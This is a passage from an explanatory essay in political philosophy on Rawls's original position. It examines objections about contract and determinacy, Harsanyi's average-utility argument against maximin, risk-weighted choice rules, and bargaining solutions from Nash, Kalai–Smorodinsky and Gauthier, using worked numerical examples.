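The objection shows that the outcome depends on which theories the person describing the parties regards as settled, but not that such parties are impossible. Rawls comes close to acknowledging this dependence when he says that, other things being equal, a conception of justice is better if it rests on simpler general facts. That preference would exclude some intricate theories but would not settle a dispute about incentives.

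### One person's choice

Several critics have argued that the 1971 parties do not make a contract. Wolff says that a problem in bargaining theory has become a problem in the theory of rational choice, which studies how a single person should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection and refers to Jean Hampton and David Gauthier. In a contract, each side gives something in return for something else. People who don't know what they have to offer or what they stand to gain can't do this, so one party would be enough.

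Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre doubt that even one person could choose principles in the original position. In the encyclopedia's summary, they hold that nobody can choose ethical principles rationally without knowing her main purposes in life or the values of her community. Rawls answers that primary goods give her a sufficient basis for choosing. How well this answer works depends partly on whether she can decide how much weight each good should have in the index.

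The loss of the contract matters because Rawls wanted the contract to prevent a whole society from being treated like one person, as he thought utilitarians do. If his own model has only one person choosing, she may be tempted to reason the same way and risk a poor place for a good chance of a rich one. Utilitarians can also use a single impartial chooser. The encyclopedia describes versions in which she knows everything, including everyone's desires, except which person she is. Rawls's party knows much less, but she too decides for everybody.

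Rawls knew that the word "contract" might mislead, but he defended it because it suggests several people, a division of advantages that all of them can accept, and principles that everyone knows about. So the critics have to ask whether anything in the model still depends on having more than one party.

### A promise to live with the result

The encyclopedia replies to Hampton and Gauthier that some agreements involve no bargaining. Two people who marry promise each other a shared life, and neither has to extract a concession from the other. The Pilgrims who signed the Mayflower Compact in 1620 formed a political body that was to make just and equal laws. On this view, each of Rawls's parties likewise commits herself to uphold the principles on condition that the others do, and all give up the right to renegotiate.

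This is a fair description of an agreement, and it answers the legal point about giving and receiving. But the parties exchange promises only after they have settled what to promise, and they settle that by identical reasoning, so the principles would be the same if one party wrote them down and the others signed. The reply restores agreement in the sense of a joint undertaking, but not in the sense of people with different reasons having to find terms that satisfy them all. It also doesn't help with determinacy.

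The promise can also affect the choice through what Rawls calls the strains of commitment. Rawls assumes that the parties have a sense of justice and that all of them know this, so they can rely on one another to keep whatever agreement they make. For the same reason, a rational party will not make an agreement that she knows she could not keep, or could keep only with great difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that she must be able to endorse the principles, not just obey them grudgingly, once she knows who she is, wherever she ends up. It would be bad faith to sign while hoping to back out of a bad result.

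Suppose a party considers regime D. If she turns out to be the less talented person, she will get 2, knowing that equal pay would have given her 4 and that the other person gets 15. She will also know why, because the principles are public. Rawls thinks very few people could accept this willingly and without resentment, so she should not promise to. The strains of commitment therefore count heavily against D, even if it has the best average.

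They are less help in choosing between B and C. The less talented person gets 4 under C, the same as under equal pay. She might still resent losing the extra 1 that B would give her so that somebody richer can have another 3. But the talented person could make the same kind of complaint about B, under which he gives up 3 so that she can have 1. Rawls would say that her complaint is stronger because she has less. That seems plausible, but it is a moral judgement about whose loss matters more, which goes beyond predicting which promises people can keep.

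The argument also depends on how far people can learn to accept sacrifices. The encyclopedia records a utilitarian reply to Rawls's closely related argument from publicity. For centuries people have accepted limits on their liberty for the sake of their religion, and with the right education perhaps they could do the same for the general welfare. If they could, D would cause less strain than Rawls thinks. Rawls would then ask whether we should want to raise people to accept such a low place so readily, and whether they could keep their self-respect.

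The strains of commitment restore some determinacy by ruling out regimes that people could not live with. They do less to restore the contract than their name suggests, because a single chooser could apply the same test by asking whether she could honestly keep her word in both the better position and the worse one. She would have to consider each person who will live in the society in turn, since they are the ones with different complaints.

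According to the encyclopedia, Rawls's model contains a second agreement, among the citizens of what he calls a well-ordered society, in which everyone accepts the same public principles and knows that the others do. These citizens know who they are, so their agreement is between people who differ from one another. But it is the parties who choose the principles, and they try to predict what the citizens could accept.

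### Choosing from a short list

Rawls gives the parties a list of principles to choose from and requires them to agree unanimously on the best option, which they can do by comparing two at a time. The list includes his own two principles, classical and average utilitarianism, perfectionism (which tells society to promote human excellence), and several views that balance competing principles by intuition. It also includes mixed conceptions, which keep equal liberty but replace the difference principle with average utility, sometimes with a guaranteed minimum.

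Rawls admits that this is unsatisfactory. He would have liked to state conditions that only the best conception of justice could meet, and then show that his own met them. But he sees no way to describe the parties so that they would be sure to think of the best conception, and he grants that there may not be one, since for every conception there might be a better one.

A finite list removes that last possibility. If the parties can rank every pair of items consistently, one item must come first, or several must tie for first. The list therefore does more than any of the other replies to make the choice determinate, but it does so by excluding other conceptions. As Rawls says, an argument for any conception is relative to the list, and a different list will generally need a different argument.

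The choice also depends on which regimes are on the list, even when nothing about the party changes. A party who looks only at the worse place chooses B from A, B, C and D. If we leave out B, A and C tie. If we instead add a regime that pays 8 and 5.5, she chooses it over B.

Even the actual list has some close competitors on it, as the mixed conceptions show. Average utility with a guaranteed minimum of 4 rules out D, which the strains of commitment also count against, but it selects C, whose average is 7, over B, whose average is 6. With a minimum of 5, it would select B. Either the difference principle or a suitable minimum would satisfy a party who only wants to avoid a terrible place in society, so Rawls needs a separate argument to rank his own principle first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says he needs one.

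The parties are still alike when they choose from a list, so one of them could choose for all. Some people's preferred principles may also have no chance of being chosen. Rawls later said that the list should include libertarian principles, which judge a distribution by how people came to own what they have. The encyclopedia cites the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who agreed that the parties would not choose such principles. Nozick thought this was a fault in the original position, because parties who know nothing about the past can only choose principles about how goods should end up distributed. Rawls replied that the difference principle requires no fixed pattern and treats a distribution as fair when it results from a fair social process that people actually carry out.

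### Starting from fairness

In 1971, Rawls called the theory of justice a part, perhaps the most significant part, of the theory of rational choice. He hoped eventually to show, with the rigour of a "moral geometry", that the two principles were the only choice consistent with the full description of the original position, but he admitted that his own reasoning fell well short of that. Readers like Wolff thought he was trying to derive morality from rational self-interest and very little else.

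His later writings make that reading hard to sustain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that in the original position "the Reasonable frames the Rational". He uses "rational" for the pursuit of one's own good and "reasonable" for a willingness to cooperate on terms that others can accept. The parties are only rational, and the reasonable enters through the conditions that the theorist imposes on them, above all the veil. Rawls does not think that rationality alone would lead anyone to accept those conditions, or that an unjust person must be mistaken about his own interests.

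In *Political Liberalism* (1993) Rawls calls the original position a "device of representation". The parties are artificial persons, and he increasingly describes them as trustees who each look after the interests of one citizen. The veil represents our view that certain facts are bad reasons for choosing a principle of justice. If it is wrong for me to argue for low taxes because I am rich, then a party who doesn't know whether she is rich can use only my other arguments. The encyclopedia compares her to a mathematician, who ignores her own race and income when working out a proof because they have no bearing on it.

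Rawls did not have to change much to reach this view. *A Theory of Justice* already says that claiming the parties would choose a conception of justice is equivalent to claiming that a person deliberating under certain restrictions would reach a certain conclusion. On that understanding, identical parties are not a problem. They are alike because we have removed the considerations that should not influence any of us, and one party is enough because the same considerations are open to everyone.

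This answers the complaint that the original position is a failed bargaining game, because Rawls no longer needs it to be a bargaining game. But he also gives up what Wolff found most exciting in the early work, the prospect of a theorem that would persuade people who did not already share Rawls's moral views. Someone who thinks talented people have a right to whatever they can earn will not agree that talent is a bad reason, and will see no point in reasoning as if he didn't know about his own. Rawls can still offer him an ordinary moral argument by showing how well the veil fits other convictions they share.

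The later view does not restore bargaining, and it requires agreement only among the citizens who will live under the principles. It also does not make the outcome more determinate, because a trustee who has set aside every bad reason still has to choose between B and D without knowing which of the two people she represents.

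## Maximin or average utility: the same ignorant parties, two answers

Parties who don't know their own identities can still choose different principles. A party who looks only at the worse place picks B (7 and 5), while one who goes by the average picks D (15 and 2). Rawls argued for the first kind of reasoning in the original position, and the economist John Harsanyi argued for the second.

### An equal chance of being anyone

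Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, pointed out that he had worked out a utilitarian version of the original position before Rawls published anything on the subject. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, traces the central assumption of Harsanyi's version to an article from 1953. The economist William Vickrey had proposed something similar in 1945, as De Coninck and Van De Putte note in *Original position arguments* (2024). Vickrey suggested choosing the distribution of income that someone would pick if she had an equal chance of being each member of the economy.

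The argument has two assumptions. A party acts as if she had the same chance, 1/n, of being each of the n people in her society. She is also rational in the economist's sense, which means that she maximises her expected utility: she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If a regime gives the n people utilities U₁ to Uₙ, her expected utility is

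(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

which is the society's average utility. So a party who cares only about herself will choose whatever has the highest average, without any bargaining or goodwill towards the others. The sum makes sense only if everyone's utility is on one scale, an assumption that Ken Binmore's later model tries to explain.

Harsanyi stated the equal-chance assumption in different ways at different times, and Weithman separates a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, a party has an equal chance of occupying each person's social position. In the strong version, she also imagines having that person's tastes and aims, so being the hermit means having very little income and not minding it. Rawls objected that the average in the strong version does not express anyone's expectations, because the party judges each life by the aims of the person living it and has no aims of her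 own with which to compare them.

The assumption also requires counting people, which can give a different answer from counting positions. Suppose our society has five members, one talented and four less talented, and everyone receives the payoff in his column. A party who gives equal chances to the two positions still expects 8.5 from D. If she gives equal chances to the five people, she expects only 4.6 from D and 5.4 from B, so she chooses B. Average utility is an average over people, so D maximizes it only when the talented make up more than two-sevenths of the population. Harsanyi and Rawls would therefore agree about many societies in which few people are talented.

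Harsanyi assumes that an ignorant party should count every person equally, though she has no evidence that her chance of being the talented person is 1 in 2, or 1 in 5. Weithman reports that the philosopher Lara Buchak adopts this assumption and defends it by arguing that the choice should represent the idea of treating all people equally. On this view, 1/n is a weight given to each person's life for moral reasons, so the lack of evidence doesn't matter. But the argument then needs a moral premise about how to treat people equally, and Rawls could reply that we also treat people equally when we look for terms that each of them could accept.

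### When it makes sense to look at the worst place

Rawls did not think maximin was a good rule for everyday decisions. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson 2018) collects passages in which Rawls calls maximin irrational when the probabilities are known, declines to recommend it for every case of uncertainty, and denies that the parties have any special dislike of risk.

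In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that maximin suits a choice with three features. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities. She cares very little about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her. And the other options have possible outcomes that she could hardly accept. He argues that the original position has all three features.

Rawls secures the first feature by not letting his parties use the principle of insufficient reason. They have to ignore estimates of likelihood "not supported by particular facts". According to Gustafsson, Rawls's reason is that the parties should not estimate what the veil is there to hide.

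This is a fair objection to treating 1/n as a fact about the world, but it doesn't establish maximin. A party who went by expected utility would prefer B to D only if she put her chance of being the talented person below 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent. She has no more evidence for that estimate than for one-half. Rawls can say that his party makes no estimate, but then the other two features have to justify her choice of B.

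The second feature is hard to find in our table because the numbers measure how well each person's life goes. A rise from 5 to 15 is by definition a large benefit, and a party has no reason to be indifferent to it. Suppose instead that the numbers measure income, and that each unit above 5 adds only a tenth as much to a person's life as a unit below 5. The two places in B are then worth 5.2 and 5, which average 5.1. Those in D are worth 6 and 2, which average 4, and C averages 4.75. Harsanyi's party now chooses B as well. If we keep the original numbers but turn the worse place in D back into slavery, at minus 100, she rejects D.

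So the two rules tend to agree when the second and third features are strongly present. They disagree about societies where the better place is much better and the worse place is bearable. Average utility with a guaranteed minimum, which Rawls calls restricted utility, is therefore a serious rival to the difference principle, because the minimum already rules out the intolerable outcomes. In the draft paper *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) holds that Rawls is not entitled to any of his three conditions when he compares the difference principle with restricted utility.

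Harsanyi thought that maximin would lead to absurd decisions. As Gustafsson puts the problem, it requires us to make the worst possible outcome less bad, however unlikely that outcome is and whatever we are likely to lose by doing so. A person who followed it every day would never cross a road to collect a prize, because the worst result of crossing is being killed. Harsanyi also complained that Rawls's theory would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fortunate in some way, including people in reasonably good health. The difference principle, for example, prefers a regime that gives everyone 5.1 to one that gives some people 1,000 and others 5.

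Rawls argued, as Otsuka reports, that examples like the last one will not arise, because a society with equal liberties, fair opportunities and scope for redistribution would not face choices in which a tiny gain for the worst off requires a huge loss for everyone else. If he is right about the economics, such examples are no threat to the difference principle in practice. A party who relies on this answer need not think that 5.1 for everyone is better than 1,000 and 5, only that nobody will ever have to choose between them.

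### Risks that remain once the parties know who they are

Gustafsson tries to refute the difference principle without assigning the parties any probability of being a particular person. He uses risks that people face after they know who they are, such as illness or a change in the economy. These risks can have an objective basis, and on his reading Rawls allows the parties to reason about them.

In his first case, Alice and Bob can adopt one of two basic structures for their society. The safe one gives each of them 2. The risky one gives one of them 5 and the other 1, with an even chance of each getting the 5. If the difference principle is applied to whoever is worse off after the chance event, it favours the safe structure, because someone is certain to get only 1 under the risky one. But the risky structure gives both Alice and Bob an expected 3, so a party can see that she would do better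 with it on average without knowing which of them she is.

A stricter version of the principle ranks structures by the worst outcome anyone could face. In the second case, it ranks a structure that gives Alice 2 and Bob 3 for certain above one that gives everybody a 99 per cent chance of 101 and a 1 per cent chance of 1, with both getting the same amount either way. A concern for equality can't explain this ranking, because only the risky structure guarantees that Alice and Bob end up equal.

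Rawls avoids the problem in both cases because he usually applied the difference principle to people's expectations. We first work out how well each person can expect to do, and then make the lowest expectation as high as possible. Under this version, we choose the risky structure in both cases. But this version runs into trouble when people can change their minds.

In the third case, Alice and Bob can take 4 each or adopt a structure that gives one of them 9 and the other 1, again with even chances. Once they know the result, they may switch to 3 each. Before the draw, the risky structure gives both an expectation of 5, so under the principle they choose it. Afterwards, one of them would get 1, so under the principle they switch, and both end up with 3. If they foresee this, they will take 4 at the start. Either way, they do worse than the 5 each could have expected by sticking to the risky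 structure.

One remedy is to choose a plan at some initial moment and stay with it. Gustafsson replies that nothing justifies treating any particular moment as the starting point, because generations overlap and the parties must reach the same principles whenever they enter the original position.

A defender of Rawls could answer the third case with the strains of commitment. The loser of the draw would have to live on 1 and watch the winner enjoy 9, knowing that they could each have 3. If people could not honestly promise to accept this, an expectation of 5 was never available, and the 4 that they would take with foresight is the best they can do. This reply works for the numbers in the case. But if the loser got 2.9 instead of 1, he would be giving up only 0.1 by keeping his promise, and each person's expectation before the draw would be 5.95. The difference principle would still require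 the switch to 3 each, though it is hard to believe that the strain would be too much for anybody.

The argument gives the parties a reason to want some exceptions to the difference principle. It does not show that they would choose average utility, and Gustafsson does not claim that it does.

### Rules between the two

A party could use risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that Buchak proposes and Weithman sets out. It falls between considering only the worst place and counting every gain in full. The rule starts from the worst payoff, the least the chooser can get, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well.

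For two places, the value of a regime is

lower payoff + r(p) × (higher payoff − lower payoff)

where p is the chance of the higher payoff and r is a function that describes the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is zero for every probability below 1, it is maximin. One of Buchak's examples of a cautious attitude is r(p) = p², so an even chance of a gain counts for only a quarter of the gain.

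| Regime | Maximin | Equal-chance average | Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| D | 2 | 8.5 | 5.25 |

With this attitude to risk, B and C tie for first place, but small changes to the exponent alter the choice. If we replace the exponent 2 with 2.1, the party picks B. With 1.9 she picks C, and with 1.8 she picks D.

Buchak chooses which attitude to use by applying a principle about choosing for others. When we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for him as though he had the most cautious reasonable one. If the parties kept their own attitudes, they could disagree again. The resulting social rule gives some weight to everyone and extra weight to people who are relatively badly off. This compromise is attractive, but to get a determinate outcome for the four regimes we would have to know whether the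 limit of reasonable caution lies at 1.8 or 2.1, which seems more than anyone could know.

Caution about the probabilities themselves, which decision theorists call ambiguity aversion, has a similar effect. Suppose a party won't put her chance of being talented at exactly one-half, but accepts that it lies between 30 and 70 per cent. If she judges each regime by its lowest expected payoff within that range, she picks D, at 5.9. With a range from 20 to 80 per cent, she picks B, at 5.4. If she accepts any probability from 0 to 100 per cent, her rule is the same as maximin. Rawls's ban on probabilities would then lead to maximin, but only for a party who is willing to judge each regime by the probability least favourable to it.

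#### Do the parties know how many people are in each class?

Weithman objects to the equal-chance assumption that Buchak shares with Harsanyi. To apply her rule to Rawls's problem, a party must know which social positions would exist under each principle and how many people would hold them. He doubts that anyone could know this about average utilitarianism. A society that maximised average welfare would have to attract enough firefighters, doctors and teachers, and the wages required depend on how people value leisure, whom they have to support, and how much they envy their neighbours. Even knowing all this, we might be unable to predict where the labour market would settle.

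Buchak replies with a case in which social scientists discover that a certain arrangement always puts 60 per cent of people in the upper class. A party could use this fact without favouring herself, because she still would not know which class she belongs to. Buchak therefore sees no reason to hide it from her.

Weithman agrees that such knowledge would not make the party partial, but he says the veil has a second purpose. Principles for society's basic structure should hold for people simply as free and equal moral persons. If the parties chose a principle because of the class sizes in one society, it would apply only to societies like that one. People also could not use it to criticise the conditions that produced those classes, such as an unequal balance of power between employers and workers, because the parties would have taken those conditions as given.

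His objection shows that Rawls and Buchak disagree about morality as well as about probability. She wants the original position to represent impartiality, and he also wants it to represent people's freedom from the accidents of their own society. But an equal-chance party does not always need to know the class sizes. If the party cares about an index of primary goods, she can work out that no principle offers her a higher expectation than one that maximises the average of that index in whatever society she joins, whether the talented are half the population or a fifth.

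This shortcut doesn't work for a principle that maximises welfare, because Rawls's parties want primary goods. It is also less useful to Buchak's party, because the weight she gives a payoff depends on its rank among all the payoffs she might receive, including those in societies that turn out not to be hers.

### Equal division as the starting point

In his last full defence of the difference principle, *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls relied less on maximin and more on reciprocity, the idea that social cooperation should benefit everyone compared with a suitable baseline. His baseline is an equal division of income and wealth.

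Otsuka explains the argument with a curve that Rawls uses. Where the curve starts, taxes on high earnings are so heavy that everyone ends up with the same income, and few people acquire demanding skills. As the tax rate falls, output rises and both the better off and the worse off gain, until the worse off reach their highest income. Beyond this point, the better off can gain only if the worse off lose. Rawls says that the parties would agree to lower the tax rate to this point and no further.

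In our table, A is the equal division and B is the peak. Both people gain by moving from A to B, and any further move makes the less talented person worse off. Reciprocity also rules out D, since it gives her 2 and equal division gives her 4. This gives Rawls a reason, independent of how cautious anyone is, to reject the regime with the highest average.

But the argument has more difficulty with the extra regime from earlier, under which the talented person gets 9 and the other gets 4.5. Both do better under it than under A. If we compare it with A first and make it the new baseline, moving to B takes 2 from the talented person to give the other 0.5, so one gains at the other's expense. Rawls reaches B only because he moves along the curve from heavy taxes to light ones and meets B first. Otsuka argues that nothing justifies taking the options in that order. Robert Nozick had made a related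 complaint. He asked why, if the worse endowed may offer to cooperate only on terms that give them as much as possible, the better endowed may not do the same.

Otsuka finds a better argument in Rawls's remark that other principles ask too much of the worse off. On this reading, reciprocity means that nobody could reasonably reject the terms when we compare people's claims in pairs. The talented person who prefers the extra regime to B has to justify getting 9 instead of 7 at the expense of someone who would have less than him under either regime.

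This way of comparing claims can conflict with a choice behind the veil. Otsuka uses Thomas Nagel's example of a family with two children deciding where to live. In the city, the healthy child's well-being will be 20 and the disabled child's will be 10. In the suburb, the figures are 25 and 6. The suburb has the higher total, but the disabled child has the stronger claim because he is worse off, so the family should choose the city.

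Suppose there is one child with an even chance of being healthy or disabled. The suburb offers him an expected 15.5 and the city 15, so it seems reasonable to choose the suburb for his sake. A party behind the veil who assumes an equal chance of being either of two children treats them as if they were this one child. But the one child risks a loss in return for a chance of a gain, whereas with two children the disabled one loses and gets nothing in return. Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat society like one person therefore applies fully to Harsanyi's argument.

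But comparing the claims of real people requires knowing who they are. Otsuka imagines two economies. One rewards mathematical skill and, under the difference principle, pays mechanics $50,000 and mathematicians $75,000. The other rewards manual skill and, under restricted utility, pays mechanics $100,000 and mathematicians $40,000. If a society adopts the first arrangement, we can't tell the mechanics that it benefits them, since they would earn twice as much under the second.

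He answers by comparing the two groups' complaints. The mechanics could complain that they are $50,000 below what they might have had, and the mathematicians, under the second arrangement, that they are $35,000 below. But the mathematicians would be poorer than the mechanics in absolute terms, and they would face a gap of $60,000 rather than $25,000. He judges that this favours the difference principle, though he allows that restricted utility might be preferable if it offered larger gains at a smaller cost.

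This defence departs from the original position because it depends on tracking the same mechanic from one economy to the other, which a party behind the veil can't do for herself. An outsider who knew everyone's identity could do it impartially, since she would have no stake in the result. So the best version of the reciprocity argument reaches its conclusion by putting back the differences between people that the veil removed, and it still requires a judgement about how much each kind of complaint should count.

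### Which social rules can the original position support?

Rawls and Harsanyi each argue that the original position supports one particular social rule. De Coninck and Van De Putte ask more generally which social rules an argument of this kind could support.

They start from a "choice scenario", which consists of a set of people, a set of alternatives, a set of states (the ways the world might turn out, with no information about their probabilities), and numbers measuring how well each person fares under each alternative in each state. A social choice rule picks acceptable alternatives for society as a whole, and an individual choice rule picks them from one person's point of view.

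Their running example has two people, two states and three alternatives. Each pair in the table gives the first person's payoff, then the second's. The last four columns show how four social rules score the alternatives, and each rule chooses the alternative with the highest score.

| Alternative | State 1 | State 2 | Lowest payoff of all | Average of all payoffs | Lower of the two personal averages | Average of the lowest payoffs in each state |
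|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| b | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 6, 0 | 0, 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To put the two people in the original position, we suppose that neither knows which person she is or which state holds. The two states become four, because in each state she could be the first person or the second. Under c, she might get 6, 0, 0 or 2, and the other person faces the same four possibilities.

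The original position supports a social rule if some individualistic rule, applied by each person behind the veil, always picks exactly the same alternatives as the social rule. An individualistic rule must depend only on the chooser's own payoffs, not on how we label the states or the alternatives, and its choice must stay the same if we copy every state the same number of times.

Maximin and equal-chance expected utility both meet these conditions. Behind the veil, the lowest payoff is 1 for a and b and 0 for c, so maximin selects a and b, as does the rule in the first scoring column. Equal-chance expected utility selects c, which has the highest average. In this framework, therefore, Rawls's argument from maximin to the difference principle and Harsanyi's argument from expected utility to average utility are both valid.

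The other two rules pick a, but no individualistic rule can support them. The theorem explains why with two axioms.

Under the first axiom, a social rule's choice must not depend on which person gets which payoff within a state. If we swap the two people's payoffs in one state for every alternative, the choice must stay the same. After such a swap in state 1, alternative b gives the people 2 and 1 in state 1, and still 1 and 3 in state 2. The lower personal average under b rises from 1 to 1.5, so b now ties with a. This changes the choice under the rule that ranks alternatives by the lower personal average, so that rule violates the axiom.

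The second axiom requires indifference to the state in which a person gets each payoff, so swapping one person's payoffs between the two states, again for every alternative, must not change the choice. After this swap for the first person, all three alternatives score 1 on the rule that averages each state's lowest payoff. That rule chose only a before the swap, so it violates the second axiom.

According to the theorem, the original position can support a social rule if and only if the rule satisfies both axioms. One direction is fairly intuitive. A person behind the veil might be anyone in any state, so the permitted swaps only rearrange the payoffs she might receive. Her rule depends only on those payoffs, not on the labels of the states, so rearranging them can't change her choice. For the other direction, De Coninck and Van De Putte take any social rule that satisfies the axioms and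 build an individualistic rule from it. Under this rule, a person imagines a society in which everyone receives the same payoffs as she does, and she chooses whatever the social rule would give there. They prove that this individualistic rule, used behind the veil, yields the original social rule.

The result is awkward for Rawls. The rule that looks at the lower personal average has the same form as the version of the difference principle that Gustafsson attributes to him, which maximises the lowest expectation. The original position can't support it in this model. (The model treats the states as equally likely for want of information, whereas Gustafsson's cases have objective probabilities, so the match is not exact.)

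It is also a problem for anyone who cares about fairness between particular people. Consider three alternatives, again with two people and two equally unknown states. Under the first, one person gets 0 and the other gets 1 in both states. Under the second, one person still gets 0 and the other 1, but they trade places between states. Under the third, both get 0 in one state and both get 1 in the other. The first looks worst because the same person always loses, and some people would prefer the third because it never leaves the two unequal. But the permitted swaps turn each of these alternatives into the others, so any social rule that the original position supports must accept all three or none.

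We could take this as a reason to give up either those intuitions about fairness or original position arguments. De Coninck and Van De Putte also suggest a third response, separating ignorance about who one is from ignorance about the state of the world. A richer model could then support the two rules that failed without supporting every possible rule. They leave the details for later work.

A great many rules pass, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them. The four regimes involve no uncertainty about the world, so the axioms require only that swapping the two people's columns leaves the choice unchanged. Maximin selects B, the equal-chance average selects D, and Buchak's rule with an exponent of 1.9 selects C. Even A is the choice if each person picks the regime whose highest payoff is lowest. That would be a silly way to choose, but it depends only on the chooser's own payoffs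 and ignores the labels. It still counts as an individualistic rule because the definition does not require her to prefer higher payoffs.

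## Gauthier's bargain: parties who keep their identities

Unlike Rawls, the philosopher David Gauthier has his parties bargain knowing their talents, their tastes and what they could get without one another. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he hoped to show that such people, each looking after his own interests, would still agree on impartial terms. If he was right, the talented person who wants D and the less talented person who wants B could reach a determinate outcome without a veil.

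To show this, Gauthier needed a theory of where rational bargaining ends up.

### The Nash solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950) describes two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are equally good at bargaining. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money and swap belongings. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while the book is worth twice as much to Jack as to Bill. Both gain from the swap because they value the objects differently, and a veil of ignorance would hide those differences from them.

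The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point:

(x − d₁) × (y − d₂)

Here x and y are the payoffs from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are the payoffs at the disagreement point. If our two people get nothing without an agreement, the products for A, B, C and D are 16, 35, 40 and 30, so the Nash solution is C.

Nash derived the product from conditions that he thought the result of a rational bargain should meet:

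- Efficiency: no available agreement would make both people better off.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility scale doesn't change the agreement.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the two people gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if they would choose a certain agreement from a large set, they still choose it after some of the others become unavailable.

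We can follow his proof with the four regimes. Scale invariance lets us divide the talented person's payoffs by 10 and the less talented person's by 4. C then becomes (1, 1), A becomes (0.4, 1), B becomes (0.7, 1.25) and D becomes (1.5, 0.5). None of these pairs adds up to more than 2. A larger problem that contains every pair of payoffs adding up to 2 or less looks the same from both sides, so by symmetry and efficiency the two people would settle on (1, 1). The original problem is part of this larger one and also contains (1, 1), so by independence they still choose (1, 1), which is C.

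The theorem assumes that the set of possible agreements is convex, meaning that any average of two available agreements is also available. Lotteries provide these averages. For example, a coin toss between B and D gives expected payoffs of 11 and 3.5. We have treated the regimes as a fixed list without lotteries. We can still apply the formula to them, but the theorem no longer guarantees a single answer. If D's payoffs were 20 and 2, for instance, it would tie with C.

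The formula is scale invariant, so it doesn't require comparing one person's gains with the other's. Binmore (1988) thinks ethical decisions require such comparisons, so he concludes in *Social Contract II* that the Nash solution has no merit as an ethical concept. He uses it to predict what self-interested bargainers would agree on under ideal conditions, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether we like the prediction.

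### The axiom on which Kalai and Smorodinsky differ

Suppose D gives the less talented person 3 instead of 2, and nothing else changes. D's product rises from 30 to 45, and the Nash solution moves from C to D. She now gets 3 instead of 4, so an improvement in her options has made her worse off.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a solution that avoids this. It keeps efficiency, scale invariance and symmetry, but replaces independence with monotonicity. Suppose the possible agreements change so that, whatever one person demands, at least as much is left for the other as before, while the disagreement point and the best payoff each person could hope for stay the same. Monotonicity requires that the other person not end up with less.

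To find their solution, we first find each person's best possible payoff, given that the other must get at least her disagreement payoff. If both disagreement payoffs are zero, these are 15 for the talented person and 5 for the less talented one. Starting from the disagreement point, we then raise both people's payoffs in proportion to their largest possible gains until we can go no further. With a fixed list of regimes, we usually can't keep the proportions exact, so we choose the regime in which the smaller of the two proportional gains is largest.

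| Regime | Product of gains | Talented person's share of his largest gain | Less talented person's share of hers | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 27% | 80% | 27% |
| B | 35 | 47% | 100% | 47% |
| C | 40 | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| D | 30 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Both solutions select C here. If D gives her 3, the smaller share under D rises to 60 per cent, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is still C.

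This looks a lot like maximin. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended the idea to any number of people and proved that his version is a maximin rule applied to rescaled utilities, with ties broken by the next-lowest person's utility. Because of the rescaling, the rule treats the talented person as worse off under C, where he has the smaller share, although he has 10 and she has 4. Rawls would compare the payoffs themselves and choose B.

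Binmore doubts that rational bargaining requires monotonicity, because in the bargaining games he finds most natural, better options sometimes don't give someone a stronger bargaining position. He mentions a game by Hervé Moulin that does produce the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Its players first bid probabilities for the right to propose an agreement, and a referee then runs a lottery. Binmore asks who organised this game and what makes the players obey the rules.

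### Claims and concessions

Gauthier (1985), in *Bargaining and Justice*, argues against the independence axiom. In his own account, bargaining has two stages. Each person first claims the most he could get from cooperation without pushing the other below her starting position. They then make concessions until their demands are compatible. Gauthier measures a concession as a fraction of what the person stood to gain:

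relative concession = (claim − payoff) / (claim − starting payoff)

Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the agreement whose largest relative concession is as small as possible. If both people start from zero, the talented person claims 15 and the less talented person claims 5. Under C, the talented person concedes a third of his claim and the less talented person concedes a fifth of hers. B would require him to concede 53 per cent, and D would require her to concede 60 per cent, so the principle selects C.

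For two people, Gauthier's solution is equivalent to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* describes relative concession and relative advantage as two measures of the same outcome, since someone who concedes a third of his possible gain receives the other two-thirds.

Claims also explain why Gauthier can't accept the independence axiom. Suppose we add a regime that pays the talented person 30 and the less talented person 1. Its product is 30, so the Nash solution stays at C. But the talented person now claims 30, and under C he would concede two-thirds of his claim. Under D he concedes half and she concedes 60 per cent, so Gauthier's rule switches from C to D. She loses 2 because of a regime that nobody adopts. The independence axiom treats that regime as irrelevant, but under Gauthier's rule it matters because it changes how much of his claim the talented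 person gives up by settling for 10.

This seems a weak reason for her to accept less. She could answer that he never had a prospect of getting 30, since she would not have agreed to it. Binmore raises a related doubt about the whole first stage. Both people already know what each could claim, so announcing the claims gives them no new information, and it isn't clear why rational bargainers would let the claims affect the result.

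### How the disagreement point changes the result

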